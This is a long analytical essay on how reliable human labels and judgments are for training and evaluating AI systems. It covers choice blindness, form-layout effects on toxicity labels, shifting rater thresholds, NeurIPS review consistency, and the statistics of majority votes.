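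Requests can be reworded too. PluriHarms contains three pairs of harmful requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. The same person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize its power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to the wording, but nobody in this dataset rated an identical request twice, so some of the gap could be noise in each person's ratings.

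### Defending a verdict they didn't give

Some raters will defend a choice they never made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the best-known early experiment, researchers secretly swapped photographs of faces after people had picked the more attractive one. Wu adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers and sometimes had to explain their choice on the next page. On four of the 20 trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading saying they had chosen it.

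Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some raters had kept track of their original choice, however. In 69 trials, the explanation fitted the answer that the person had really chosen. In 42 it fitted the swapped one, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Only one answer was on the screen, so to object, raters had to remember the original well and be willing to tell the researchers that their website was wrong. They may also have found it hard to tell which answer was better, given how rarely they matched the dataset's labels.

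The experiment casts doubt on a common safeguard, which is to ask raters to explain their choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked raters to justify every preference in a sentence or two. A rater who can write a plausible justification for the answer she rejected could do the same for an answer she picked carelessly. The experiment doesn't show that the verdicts were wrong, because the computer had recorded them before the swap.

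### When a near-certain preference slips by one point

In the Bradley–Terry formula, leads add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. Since leads are log-odds, the odds themselves multiply:

odds of A over C = odds of A over B × odds of B over C

Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that this makes some predictions very sensitive to small changes. Suppose raters prefer A to B 99% of the time (odds of 99 to 1) and B to C 1% of the time (odds of 1 to 99). The product of these odds is 1, so the formula predicts that A and C will split the votes evenly. If the first figure drops to 98%, its odds fall to 49 to 1, the product falls to 49/99, and A's predicted share against C falls to about 33%.

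| Raters who prefer A to B | Predicted share who prefer A to C, when 1% prefer B to C |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 91% |
| 99.5% | 67% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 98% | 33% |
| 95% | 16% |
| 90% | 8% |

When A and C are evenly matched and a share *p* of raters prefer A to B, the predicted share preferring A to C changes 1/(4*p*(1 − *p*)) times as fast as *p* does, which is about 25 times as fast at 99% and 1.6 times at 80%. The factor grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%, so no single *K* of the kind used in the debate proofs would cover every case. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same problem affects any model in which the preference is a smooth, steadily rising function of the difference in scores. In their example, B beats C 2% of the time, and A's share against B rises from 98.01% to 99.99%. They report that A's share against C then rises from 50% to 96%, but their formula gives 99.5% instead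 of 96%.

There is no amplification in log-odds. Going from 99% to 98% halves A's odds against both B and C. But raters' verdicts can't measure a near-certain preference that precisely. Distinguishing 98% from 99% by two standard errors takes about 1,200 verdicts on each pair, and datasets such as HelpSteer3 have three to five.

A slight change in carelessness could also move the first figure by a point. If raters always meant to choose A over B but clicked the wrong button 2% of the time instead of 1%, the recorded preference would fall from 99% to 98%. (If they became equally careless about B and C, that preference would rise from 1% to 2%, and the two errors would cancel.)

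Xu and Kankanhalli's result is mathematical, and they didn't test it on human raters. It concerns three answers, whereas a real reward model fits its scores to many comparisons at once. Asking raters to compare A with C directly would correct a bad prediction, but developers can do that for only a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot might write.

### What noisy labels do to a reward model

Random labeling errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores before they change its ranking. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B. If 10% of the labels flip at random, the recorded share falls to 82%, and A's lead in score drops from 2.2 to 1.5. If 30% flip, the share is 66% and the lead only 0.7, but A is still ahead. With enough data, the ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

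Wu's experiments followed this pattern. He trained two kinds of reward model on 160,800 pairs after flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels, then tested them on pairs with the original labels. For the smaller model, flipping 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss most of the damage, because the average difference between the model's scores for the better and worse answers had already halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped. For the larger model, that difference halved at about 33%.

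Flipping the preferences in the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping those in the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Wu connects this to close calls, where raters are least reliable. But the experiment overstates the harm from real indecision because it reversed every one of those close pairs, and raters who couldn't decide would get about half of them right by chance.

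### What more ratings and stated strength recover

Asking more people is a good way to reduce the effect of independent errors. In the text condition of Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, a single rating had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 would mean that all the variation came from the answers rather than the raters. Averaging about nine ratings raised it to 0.74. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, researchers repeatedly split their data into random halves, and the overall preferences in the two halves had a reliability of about 0.97.

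A single lawyer's verdict favored the better document 66.9% of the time, but pooling several lawyers' verdicts can give a more accurate result. If their errors were independent and every pair equally hard, a majority of three would be right 74% of the time and a majority of nine 86%. Yang and colleagues had about 17 verdicts for each pair of quality levels on each task, and the pooled rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. But pooling wouldn't remove a shared preference for longer documents.

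Majority votes also hide how divided the raters were. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref's majority verdicts. On average, the model gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning where raters agreed, and 66% where most of them had called the pair a tie. Training on every individual verdict lowered these figures to 67% and 58%, but didn't separate the two kinds of pair any better. A model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer, instead of a single score, was better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

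Raters can also say how strong their preference is, and developers can give the stronger verdicts more weight. Taken at face value, the retest rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply that raters gave their usual verdict about 85% of the time after "much better" and 71% after "slightly better". Weighting by log-odds would then give a "much better" verdict about twice the weight of a "slightly better" one. The researchers went further and kept only the "much better" pairs, 291 of 673. Their reward model predicted 72.8% of those verdicts correctly, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. Because they tested it only on clear preferences, the result doesn't show how much it helped to discard the other pairs.

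Ratings of how much better one answer is than another are useful only if raters mean the same thing by "slightly". In HelpSteer3, raters from one company mostly said that an answer was "better", while the average ratings from a second company clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the second company's raters had easier questions, on which the answers differed less.

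## Labeling offensive text: how the question changes the answer

A rater's answer can depend on how a form arranges its questions, even when the item and the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Annotation Sensitivity* by having 917 people label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using five versions of one form.

### Five layouts, 3,000 tweets

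Everyone read the same definitions, which described hate speech as language that expresses hatred toward a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. Offensive language was anything else that some people find highly offensive, and a single tweet could contain both. Each person got one version of the form at random and labeled up to 50 tweets. Three people labeled each tweet in each version.

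| How the questions appeared | Labels of "offensive" | Labels of "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for every tweet, then offensive language for every tweet | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for every tweet, then hate speech for every tweet | 59.0% | 31.8% |

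The choice of form changed each share by about seven percentage points, and collecting more tweets wouldn't reduce that difference. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalyzed the labels and estimated that differences between forms make the variance of these shares 13 to 15 times what sampling 3,000 tweets alone would produce.

In the debate proofs, changing the layout counts as a change of source, as does changing the wording. The average rate of "offensive" labels differs by 7.4 points between the most and least sensitive forms, so δ, the largest difference on any single tweet, is at least that big. The K-Lipschitz condition therefore guarantees nothing once *K* reaches 14, because *K*δ is then greater than 1.

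Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet across forms. For hate speech, agreement between forms (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.48 to 0.60. Much of that disagreement is probably ordinary noise, because a majority of three can easily flip when three other people vote. No second group used the same form, so the noise can't be measured directly. The effect of layout is clearer for offensive language, where alpha was 0.70 to 0.74 among the four forms that asked about the two labels separately, but only 0.63 to 0.66 between those forms and the single-screen form.

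The difference carried over to models. The researchers trained copies of BERT, a small language model often adapted to classify text, on the labels from each form. The copy trained on single-screen labels agreed less with the other four about which tweets were offensive (alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than they did with each other (0.86 to 0.90). It also scored lowest on a test set that pooled labels from all five forms, at 77.2%, compared with 80.2% for the best. But models did no better on test labels from their own form than on labels from other forms. On one of the two performance measures, the form used to collect the test labels affected scores more than the form used to collect the training labels, so a developer could report a different accuracy for the same model by testing it on labels from another form.

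### Order, fatigue and mood

Kern and colleagues can't say why people ticked fewer labels on the single screen. Hate speech came first in the list, and some people may have ticked one label and moved on. Seeing both labels together may also have made people think more about the difference between them. The researchers regret not including a sixth form with the options reversed, which would have helped separate these explanations.

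In an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and co-authors (2022), people labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. That 7.3-point difference is much larger than the 1.4 points between the two-screen forms in the table. The single screen also produced the *most* "offensive" labels, 40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% on two screens. These results make the pattern harder to explain, and they mean a developer can't correct for a layout by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

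When people went through all their tweets twice, once for each question, they answered yes less often to whichever question came second. "Offensive" labels fell from 59.0% to 54.4%, and "hate speech" labels from 33.5% to 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suspect boredom and fatigue, but answering one question about a tweet might also change how people answer the next, and they haven't tested either explanation. Interviews in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) suggest that labeling hate speech can be tiring in a way other tasks are not. One worker had to leave the computer every half hour or so when labeling hate speech, but not on other tasks. Another said that being annoyed could make them more likely to answer "non-hate speech".

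Layout affects language models' labels too, but not in the same way. Reiter and colleagues had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs. A model's labels agreed closely when they repeated a design (median kappa 0.91) and less closely when they changed it (0.76). Asking about both labels together raised the models' rate of "offensive" by 2.7 points and lowered people's by 6.0. The comparison isn't exact, because people ticked boxes in a list while the models gave two labels in a set order. Still, developers shouldn't count on a model to predict how people will respond to a new form.

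Asking the models how confident they were also raised the rate of "offensive" labels by 2.3 points. Collecting a rating with every verdict, to check whether a jump comes from the judge's belief or decision, might likewise change the verdict. None of the human forms asked for confidence, so the tweet data don't show whether asking changes people's labels too.

### When two answers are defensible

Suppose a tweet quotes a slur to criticize it, and a rater thinks "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels. If the form makes her pick one, she may pick "toxic" on Monday and "not toxic" on Thursday, so her answers look noisy even though her opinion of the tweet hasn't changed. If the form had asked for every label that could reasonably apply, she would have ticked both each time.

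Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call all the answers a rater finds reasonable her *response set*, and they call the usual instruction to pick one answer *forced choice*. They prove that we can't work out response sets from forced-choice answers unless raters have instructions on which answer to pick when several fit. Suppose, for example, that raters who find both labels reasonable pick each one half the time.

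| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Pick "toxic" under forced choice | Accept "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Tweet 2 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

Under forced choice the two tweets look the same, but a moderator who wants to remove anything most people could reasonably call toxic should remove only the second. Asking each rater twice would also distinguish the tweets, since none would contradict themselves on the first, while 40% would on the second.

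The question format matters when choosing an automated judge, a language model that rates other systems' output in place of people. Developers usually pick the model whose ratings best match people's forced-choice ratings, in which each person must pick one label. If people who see both readings of a tweet tend to pick "not toxic", and a model that sees both tends to pick "toxic", the model will score badly even though it gives the same answers as people when allowed to list both labels.

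Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the models were compared with forced-choice ratings. When they were compared with response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with people's.

The human response sets in that comparison are hypothetical, however. The existing datasets held only forced-choice ratings, so the researchers assumed that some share of the people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and tried a range of values for that share. They took the range from the models, which they could ask for either a single answer or every acceptable answer. The share varied widely between models, from about 10% to 53% for the fluency of summaries. The reversal therefore shows how badly forced choice can mislead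 a developer if people resemble the models in this respect, but not that Mistral Small is the better judge of toxicity. Some rankings changed even when the researchers assumed that people would never accept a second answer, because the models sometimes did.

### Five points, ten or a hundred

Numerical ratings give raters more room to express doubt, but someone has to choose the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items, including possibly toxic statements, summaries and chatbot answers. Each rated every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions, so 3.7 out of 5 could be converted to 74 out of 100 without losing precision.

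| Scale | Reliability of the 12 people's average | Reliability of the six models' average | Agreement between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

These figures are intraclass correlations, where 1 means identical scores. The human figures look high because they describe an average of 12 people. For one person's ratings, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. The dip at 0–10 comes mostly from the six men, whose average fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836, while the women's stayed at 0.93. With so few people, one or two who used the 0–10 scale oddly could have caused the dip, so it is weak evidence for preferring 0–5.

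The study reports more on whether models give the same score on different scales. They nearly did when rating how similar two sentences are (average correlations around 0.94). For open-ended chatbot answers, the average was 0.74, and one small model's correlation was only 0.48. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary, so chance may account for some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues don't report the same comparison for people, although each student used all three scales. That leaves open whether someone who gives an answer 4 out of 5 would also give it 80 out of 100.

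### Rare cases widen the category

A rater's cut-off can move even if the form stays the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier said were not blue.

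Students still called the bluest dots blue and the most purple ones not blue, but the response curve between them had shifted toward purple.

Warning students that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift. Students asked to answer consistently shifted slightly more than those given no instruction. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent students reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, students counted a narrower range of colors as blue.

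The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. In a study of 48 students, the half who saw fewer and fewer threatening faces began to see more threat in neutral ones. In the last study, 84 students played members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals. For half of them, clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, and those students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. The others, who kept seeing the original mix, did not. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and describe it as a natural remedy for itching.

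One explanation is that people judge an item partly by where it falls in the range they have seen and partly by how it ranks among recent items. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a follow-up by Levari that fits this account, in which the shift shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. They also note that people showed the effect when judging women's body size but not men's, which a purely automatic adjustment to the stream of items wouldn't explain.

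Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether dots were blue as the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, they showed the same effect, calling more of the ambiguous dots blue. When the computer told them after every dot whether they were right, they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

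Feedback also brought people's cut-offs closer together. Without it, each person decided what counted as blue, so the individual curves sat in different places and their average was shallower. People's measured ability to tell the colors apart was about the same in both conditions, so the flattening came from differences between judges.

### Raters and a model that improves

Developers who ask raters to flag harmful answers hope that such answers will become rare. If raters start flagging a larger share of borderline answers as this happens, the model will seem to have improved less than it has. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers from an early model, 500 are clearly harmful and 200 are borderline. Raters flag all of the clearly harmful answers and 30% of the borderline ones, for a total of 560. A later model produces 60 clearly harmful answers and 200 borderline ones. Raters would flag 120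 of these with the old cut-off, but 160 if the cut-off has shifted so that they flag half of the borderline answers.

Training on the new flags also teaches the model to avoid answers that raters used to accept, although nobody decided on a stricter policy. The same borderline answer counts as harmful 30% of the time in the old labels and 50% in the new ones. If the developer pools the two batches, this change over time looks like disagreement between raters.

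Feedback may affect which way the cut-off moves. Raters who never learn whether their labels were right are in the same position as the students who widened the category. Raters who are constantly corrected may instead start to miss the harmful answers that remain. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated airport X-rays in which people missed far more weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when half did.

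All of this is extrapolation from short experiments. The students judged hundreds of items in one sitting, whereas a model improves over weeks or months, and a rater's cut-off might return to where it was overnight. A rater who chooses the better of two answers doesn't need a cut-off for "harmful", so shifts in the cut-off may affect comparisons less than flags.

### Anchors, mixed layouts and records

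**Anchor items** are items that a developer includes, unchanged, in every batch throughout a project. If raters flag more of them in June than in January, the cut-off has moved. Levari and colleagues detected the shift in the same way, by comparing early and late answers to the same colors. The anchors need to be borderline cases, because answers to clear ones hardly change. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share flagged, at two standard errors, takes about 180 judgments in each period. Datasets with repeated measures are still rare, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives as a reason for testing its model of labeling errors on a single task.

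A developer might also keep the cut-off from shifting by continuing to add clearly harmful answers from old models. Students who kept seeing blue dots half the time showed no shift, and Levari's follow-up suggests that extreme examples of the rare category help. Telling raters the right answers is riskier, because people became much stricter when they received feedback and targets were rare. But feedback may have lasting benefits. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had already done a round with feedback didn't widen the category in a later round without it.

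Kern and colleagues recommend using several form layouts in one project. Assigning them at random shows how much the answers depend on the form, which repeating a single form cannot do. Kern and colleagues trained each model on labels from one form, so it is unknown whether a mixture produces better models. Reiter and colleagues advise comparing at least two designs, and more if a study depends on the exact share of offensive posts. A debate protocol could also use a mixture, as long as the proportions stay fixed, because the mixture then acts as one source with one yes-rate for each question.

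When two answers are often defensible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it. If a developer already has forced-choice data, they suggest asking raters for both a forced choice and a response set (every answer they consider defensible) on a small sample. In their simulations, 100 of these paired ratings were enough to choose automated judges almost as well as complete response-set data did. Real raters may find response sets more tiring, which would raise the cost.

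Nobody can repeat the measurement without a record of the instructions and layout, though keeping one doesn't make answers steadier. Kern and colleagues suggest that poor documentation may explain why researchers had trouble recreating CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two well-known collections of labeled images. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) lists 26 things that a paper can report about a labeling task, including workload, pay and quality control. When a model labels the text, Reiter and colleagues would also record the model's version, the prompt, the number of items per prompt and the date.

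## Two committees for the same papers: pass marks and majority votes

Research conferences handle borderline papers much as the tweet study handled borderline tweets. Several people give opinions, and someone turns them into a single verdict. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that rejects about three quarters of the papers it receives, has twice measured how often a second committee would have reached a different verdict.

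### One paper, two verdicts

As chairs of the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees. They look back at this experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Each paper's two copies had separate reviewers and separate area chairs, who lead the discussion and recommend a decision. The committees didn't know a second copy existed, but the papers' authors did and had to answer each set of reviews separately.

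| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random verdicts at the same acceptance rate | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The two committees agreed on 77% of papers. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would agree on 65%, because both would reject most of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than random ones would. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again.

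The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count those as agreements. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6%. In 50 cases, authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores, but just two of those papers were accepted, so these cases explain few of the 203 splits.

According to Huang, no other experiment has measured this directly. Huang estimated it from public reviews for another large conference, ICLR, by separating what a paper's reviewers agreed on from their individual noise and simulating pairs of committees. The simulated committees disagreed on roughly 20% to 25% of papers from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. For 2025, they disagreed on 30% with two reviewers each and 24% with four, so doubling the reviewers removed only about a fifth of the disagreement.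 These estimates are probably too low, because when Huang set the simulation to match NeurIPS in 2021, with four reviewers, it gave 21.9%, while the experiment found 26.6%.

### How moderate noise splits verdicts

In 2021 the two committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.586. If the averages followed a bell curve and each committee accepted its top 22.7%, the committees would disagree on about 22% of papers, close to the 23.0% that Beygelzimer and colleagues observed. A pass mark applied to moderately noisy scores is therefore enough to explain that level of disagreement.

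A correlation of 0.586 means that about 59% of the variation in a committee's averages reflects something both committees saw in the papers. We can call this shared part quality, though it may include shared mistakes. The other 41% is noise particular to one committee. A paper whose quality is exactly at the pass mark has an even chance of passing with each committee, so the committees disagree on it half the time. They disagree 27% of the time if its quality is one standard deviation of the noise above or below the mark, and 4% of the time at two standard deviations. About 41% of papers lie within one such standard deviation of the mark, and they account for roughly three quarters of the disagreements.

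Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the responses, the respondent said that there was no real disagreement and the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the respondent thought the other committee was right. Not every split was a close call, though, since for 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

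Area chairs could also mark a decision as one they wouldn't mind moving up or down. If a movable decision counts as agreeing with the verdict next to it, disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. A looser definition of agreement can only lower the figure, but the size of the drop suggests that area chairs recognized many of the borderline papers.

Beygelzimer and colleagues used the same marks to see what would happen if the conference moved its pass mark:

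| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, with random verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (only papers chosen for talks or special mention) | 89% | 97% |
| 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| 22.7% (the actual rate) | 51% | 77% |
| 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

A stricter conference would choose its papers more arbitrarily. At the top level, one committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, and they agreed on only three. Given the noise in the scores, we would expect them to agree on about seven. The difference could be due to chance, or to committees choosing these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience, which is more a matter of taste.

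### Ten researchers judge AI safety proposals

If AI systems take over safety research, people will have to judge work that has no pass mark and often no checkable answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Human researchers agree with the labels on its 92 pairs of proposals an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model tested matched them 60% of the time.

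They collected the labels as follows:

1. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, four for each question. Each first worked alone, scoring the proposals from 1 to 5 and stating their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
3. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each researcher could revise their scores.
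4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.
5. They compared the labels with scores from researchers in the other discussion pair, who hadn't talked to the person who supplied the label.

The labels agreed with the other researchers' scores in 77.4% of the 85 pairs that weren't ties. This measures agreement between experts, since nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. One person supplied 38 of the 92 labels. The figure also depends on which pairs were kept under the limit of ten, and other random selections of pairs gave between 70% and 82%.

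Agreement was much lower before Baig and colleagues selected the clear cases. The figures below are for proposals that answered the same question:

| Preferences included | Agreement with researchers from the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least two points apart | 83% |

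The last figure comes from only 18 pairs of proposals, but the same filters gave 79% for a larger set of pairs drawn from different questions.

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only where researchers ended up sure of their views. In those cases, averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so discussion may add something that averaging doesn't, although the samples of 44 and 58 comparisons are too small to be sure. A language model sorted the recorded disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Those differences may remain however long the partners talk. The researchers also had only about six minutes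 per proposal alone and another four in discussion.

### What a majority vote does to a small shift

A label from one confident expert reflects that expert's quirks, so developers often take a vote instead. Suppose an odd number *n* of nurses vote on whether a chatbot's answer is correct, and each independently says yes with probability *p*. If *p* rises slightly, how much does the chance of a majority saying yes change?

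One nurse's switch from no to yes changes the result only if the other *n* − 1 nurses are evenly split. When *p* is 1/2, the chance of such a tie is roughly √(2/(π*n*)). Any of the *n* nurses could be the one who switches, so the steepness of the vote is about

*n* × √(2/(π*n*)) = √(2*n*/π)

With nine nurses, the exact chance of a tie among the other eight is 70/256, or 27%, which gives a steepness of 2.5. With 101 nurses, the chance of a tie among the other 100 is only 8%, but far more nurses might break it, so the steepness is 8.0.

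| Chance that each nurse says yes | Chance of a yes from a majority of 9 | Chance of a yes from a majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 55% | 66% |
| 55% | 62% | 84% |
| 60% | 73% | 98% |
| 70% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If each nurse's chance of voting yes rises from 50% to 52%, the chance of a majority voting yes rises by 5 points with nine nurses and by 16 points with 101. If the nurses gave ratings instead and each rating rose by two points, their average would rise by two points however many nurses there were.

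Voting instead shrinks small shifts in *p* when the nurses already lean clearly one way. Moving *p* from 80% to 90% raises the chance of a yes from nine nurses by only about two points. With nine voters, the vote magnifies small shifts when *p* is between about 28% and 72% and shrinks them outside that range. With 101 voters, the range narrows to between about 40% and 60%, but the vote magnifies shifts inside it more strongly.

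A majority vote among 101 raters satisfies the K-Lipschitz condition only if *K* is at least 8. A debate protocol that replaced each human answer with a large vote would get steadier answers to easy questions but less steady answers to questions that divide people.

### Errors that raters share

The calculation assumes that the nurses err independently. Suppose instead that a new form layout makes all of them more likely to say yes to a borderline answer, raising *p* from 46% to 54%. That increase is about as large as the largest layout effect on offensive-language labels. The chance that a majority of 101 nurses says yes rises from 21% to 79%. With 1,001 nurses, it rises from under 1% to over 99%. Adding nurses averages out their individual noise but not the effect of the layout, which then determines the result.

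Averages are gentler, but shared errors limit them as well. If *r* is the correlation between any two raters' errors, averaging *n* raters leaves an error variance of

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

times that of one rater. With *r* at 0.1, nine raters are worth five independent ones and 101 raters are worth about nine. No number of raters is worth more than ten.

The 2014 data suggest that reviewers on the same committee shared some of their errors. After correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer (a variance of 1.27) and half from views that a paper's reviewers had in common (1.28). If the individual opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers would cut their variance to 0.42, and the averages of two committees should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 0.42), or 0.75. They correlated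 at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with a predicted 0.50, but that is the correlation expected between two single reviewers. A correlation below 0.75 would make sense if some of the views that a committee's members shared were particular to that committee.

Discussion is a likely source. Huang cites research on ICLR in which disagreement among a paper's reviewers fell by roughly 9% to 10% after the authors replied. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees rose only from 0.575 for initial scores to 0.586 for final ones. If the members of each committee moved closer together, the two committees still did not move much closer to each other.

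Reviewers also notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, compared the individual criticisms in the 2021 reviews. Only 34% of the points raised by one committee were also raised by the other, and a single reviewer found about 6% of the issues that a large enough pool would eventually raise. More reviewers or a shared checklist can fill such gaps, but Liu and colleagues point out that a checklist may bias everyone toward the items it lists. They divide the error of a committee's average score into variance, which shrinks as reviewers are added, and squared bias, which doesn't.

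Their measure takes the average opinion of all eligible reviewers as the right answer, so a mistake that the whole field makes doesn't count as an error. Comparing two committees also misses mistakes that both make. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers based on the number of references, which would be perfectly consistent and wrong. They also found no significant correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their later citation counts.

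The same caution applies to automated judges. In *APRES* (2026), committees of AI models agreed with each other more often than the NeurIPS committees did, especially when the models came from the same family. Similar models could agree because they make similar mistakes.

Developers can test for shared errors as they do for layout effects, by comparing two panels that differ in the suspected cause, such as their training or discussion group. If two panels of 50 raters each judge several hundred borderline items and the raters err independently, the gap between the panels' yes-rates should have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the standard deviation is 15 points instead, the extra variance implies that each panel has a shared error of about 8 points on a typical item. This comparison can't detect an error common to both panels; that requires questions with known answers.

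### When to report a rate, a vote or no clear answer

A yes-rate is the best thing to report when the next step can use a number, as in reward-model training and the caffeine protocol. It preserves the difference between 52% and 90%, which a majority vote discards. The report should also give the number of raters, because a yes-rate near 50% has a standard error of about 17 percentage points with nine raters and about 5 with 101.

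A vote is more useful when someone has to act and the raters lean clearly one way. With nine raters, a reasonable rule is to require at least eight on the same side, because if each rater were equally likely to choose either side, this would happen only 4% of the time. With 101 raters, 61 on one side meets about the same standard. A vote that falls short should be reported as "no clear answer".

Under this rule, small panels often give no clear answer even when most people would agree. If 70% of all nurses would say yes, a panel of nine would reach the required margin for yes only about a fifth of the time, while a panel of 101 would reach it 99% of the time. A developer who gets "no clear answer" from nine raters should therefore ask more people before concluding that opinion is divided.

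The margin also has to allow for errors that all the raters share. If a change of layout can move the yes-rate by seven points, the 101 raters need 68 votes on one side instead of 61. A larger panel reduces the part of the margin that covers chance, but not the seven points that cover layout.

Adding a third outcome doesn't make the response smooth, because the curve is about as steep at 61 votes as it was at 51. However, a small shift can now turn a yes into "no clear answer", but almost never into a no.

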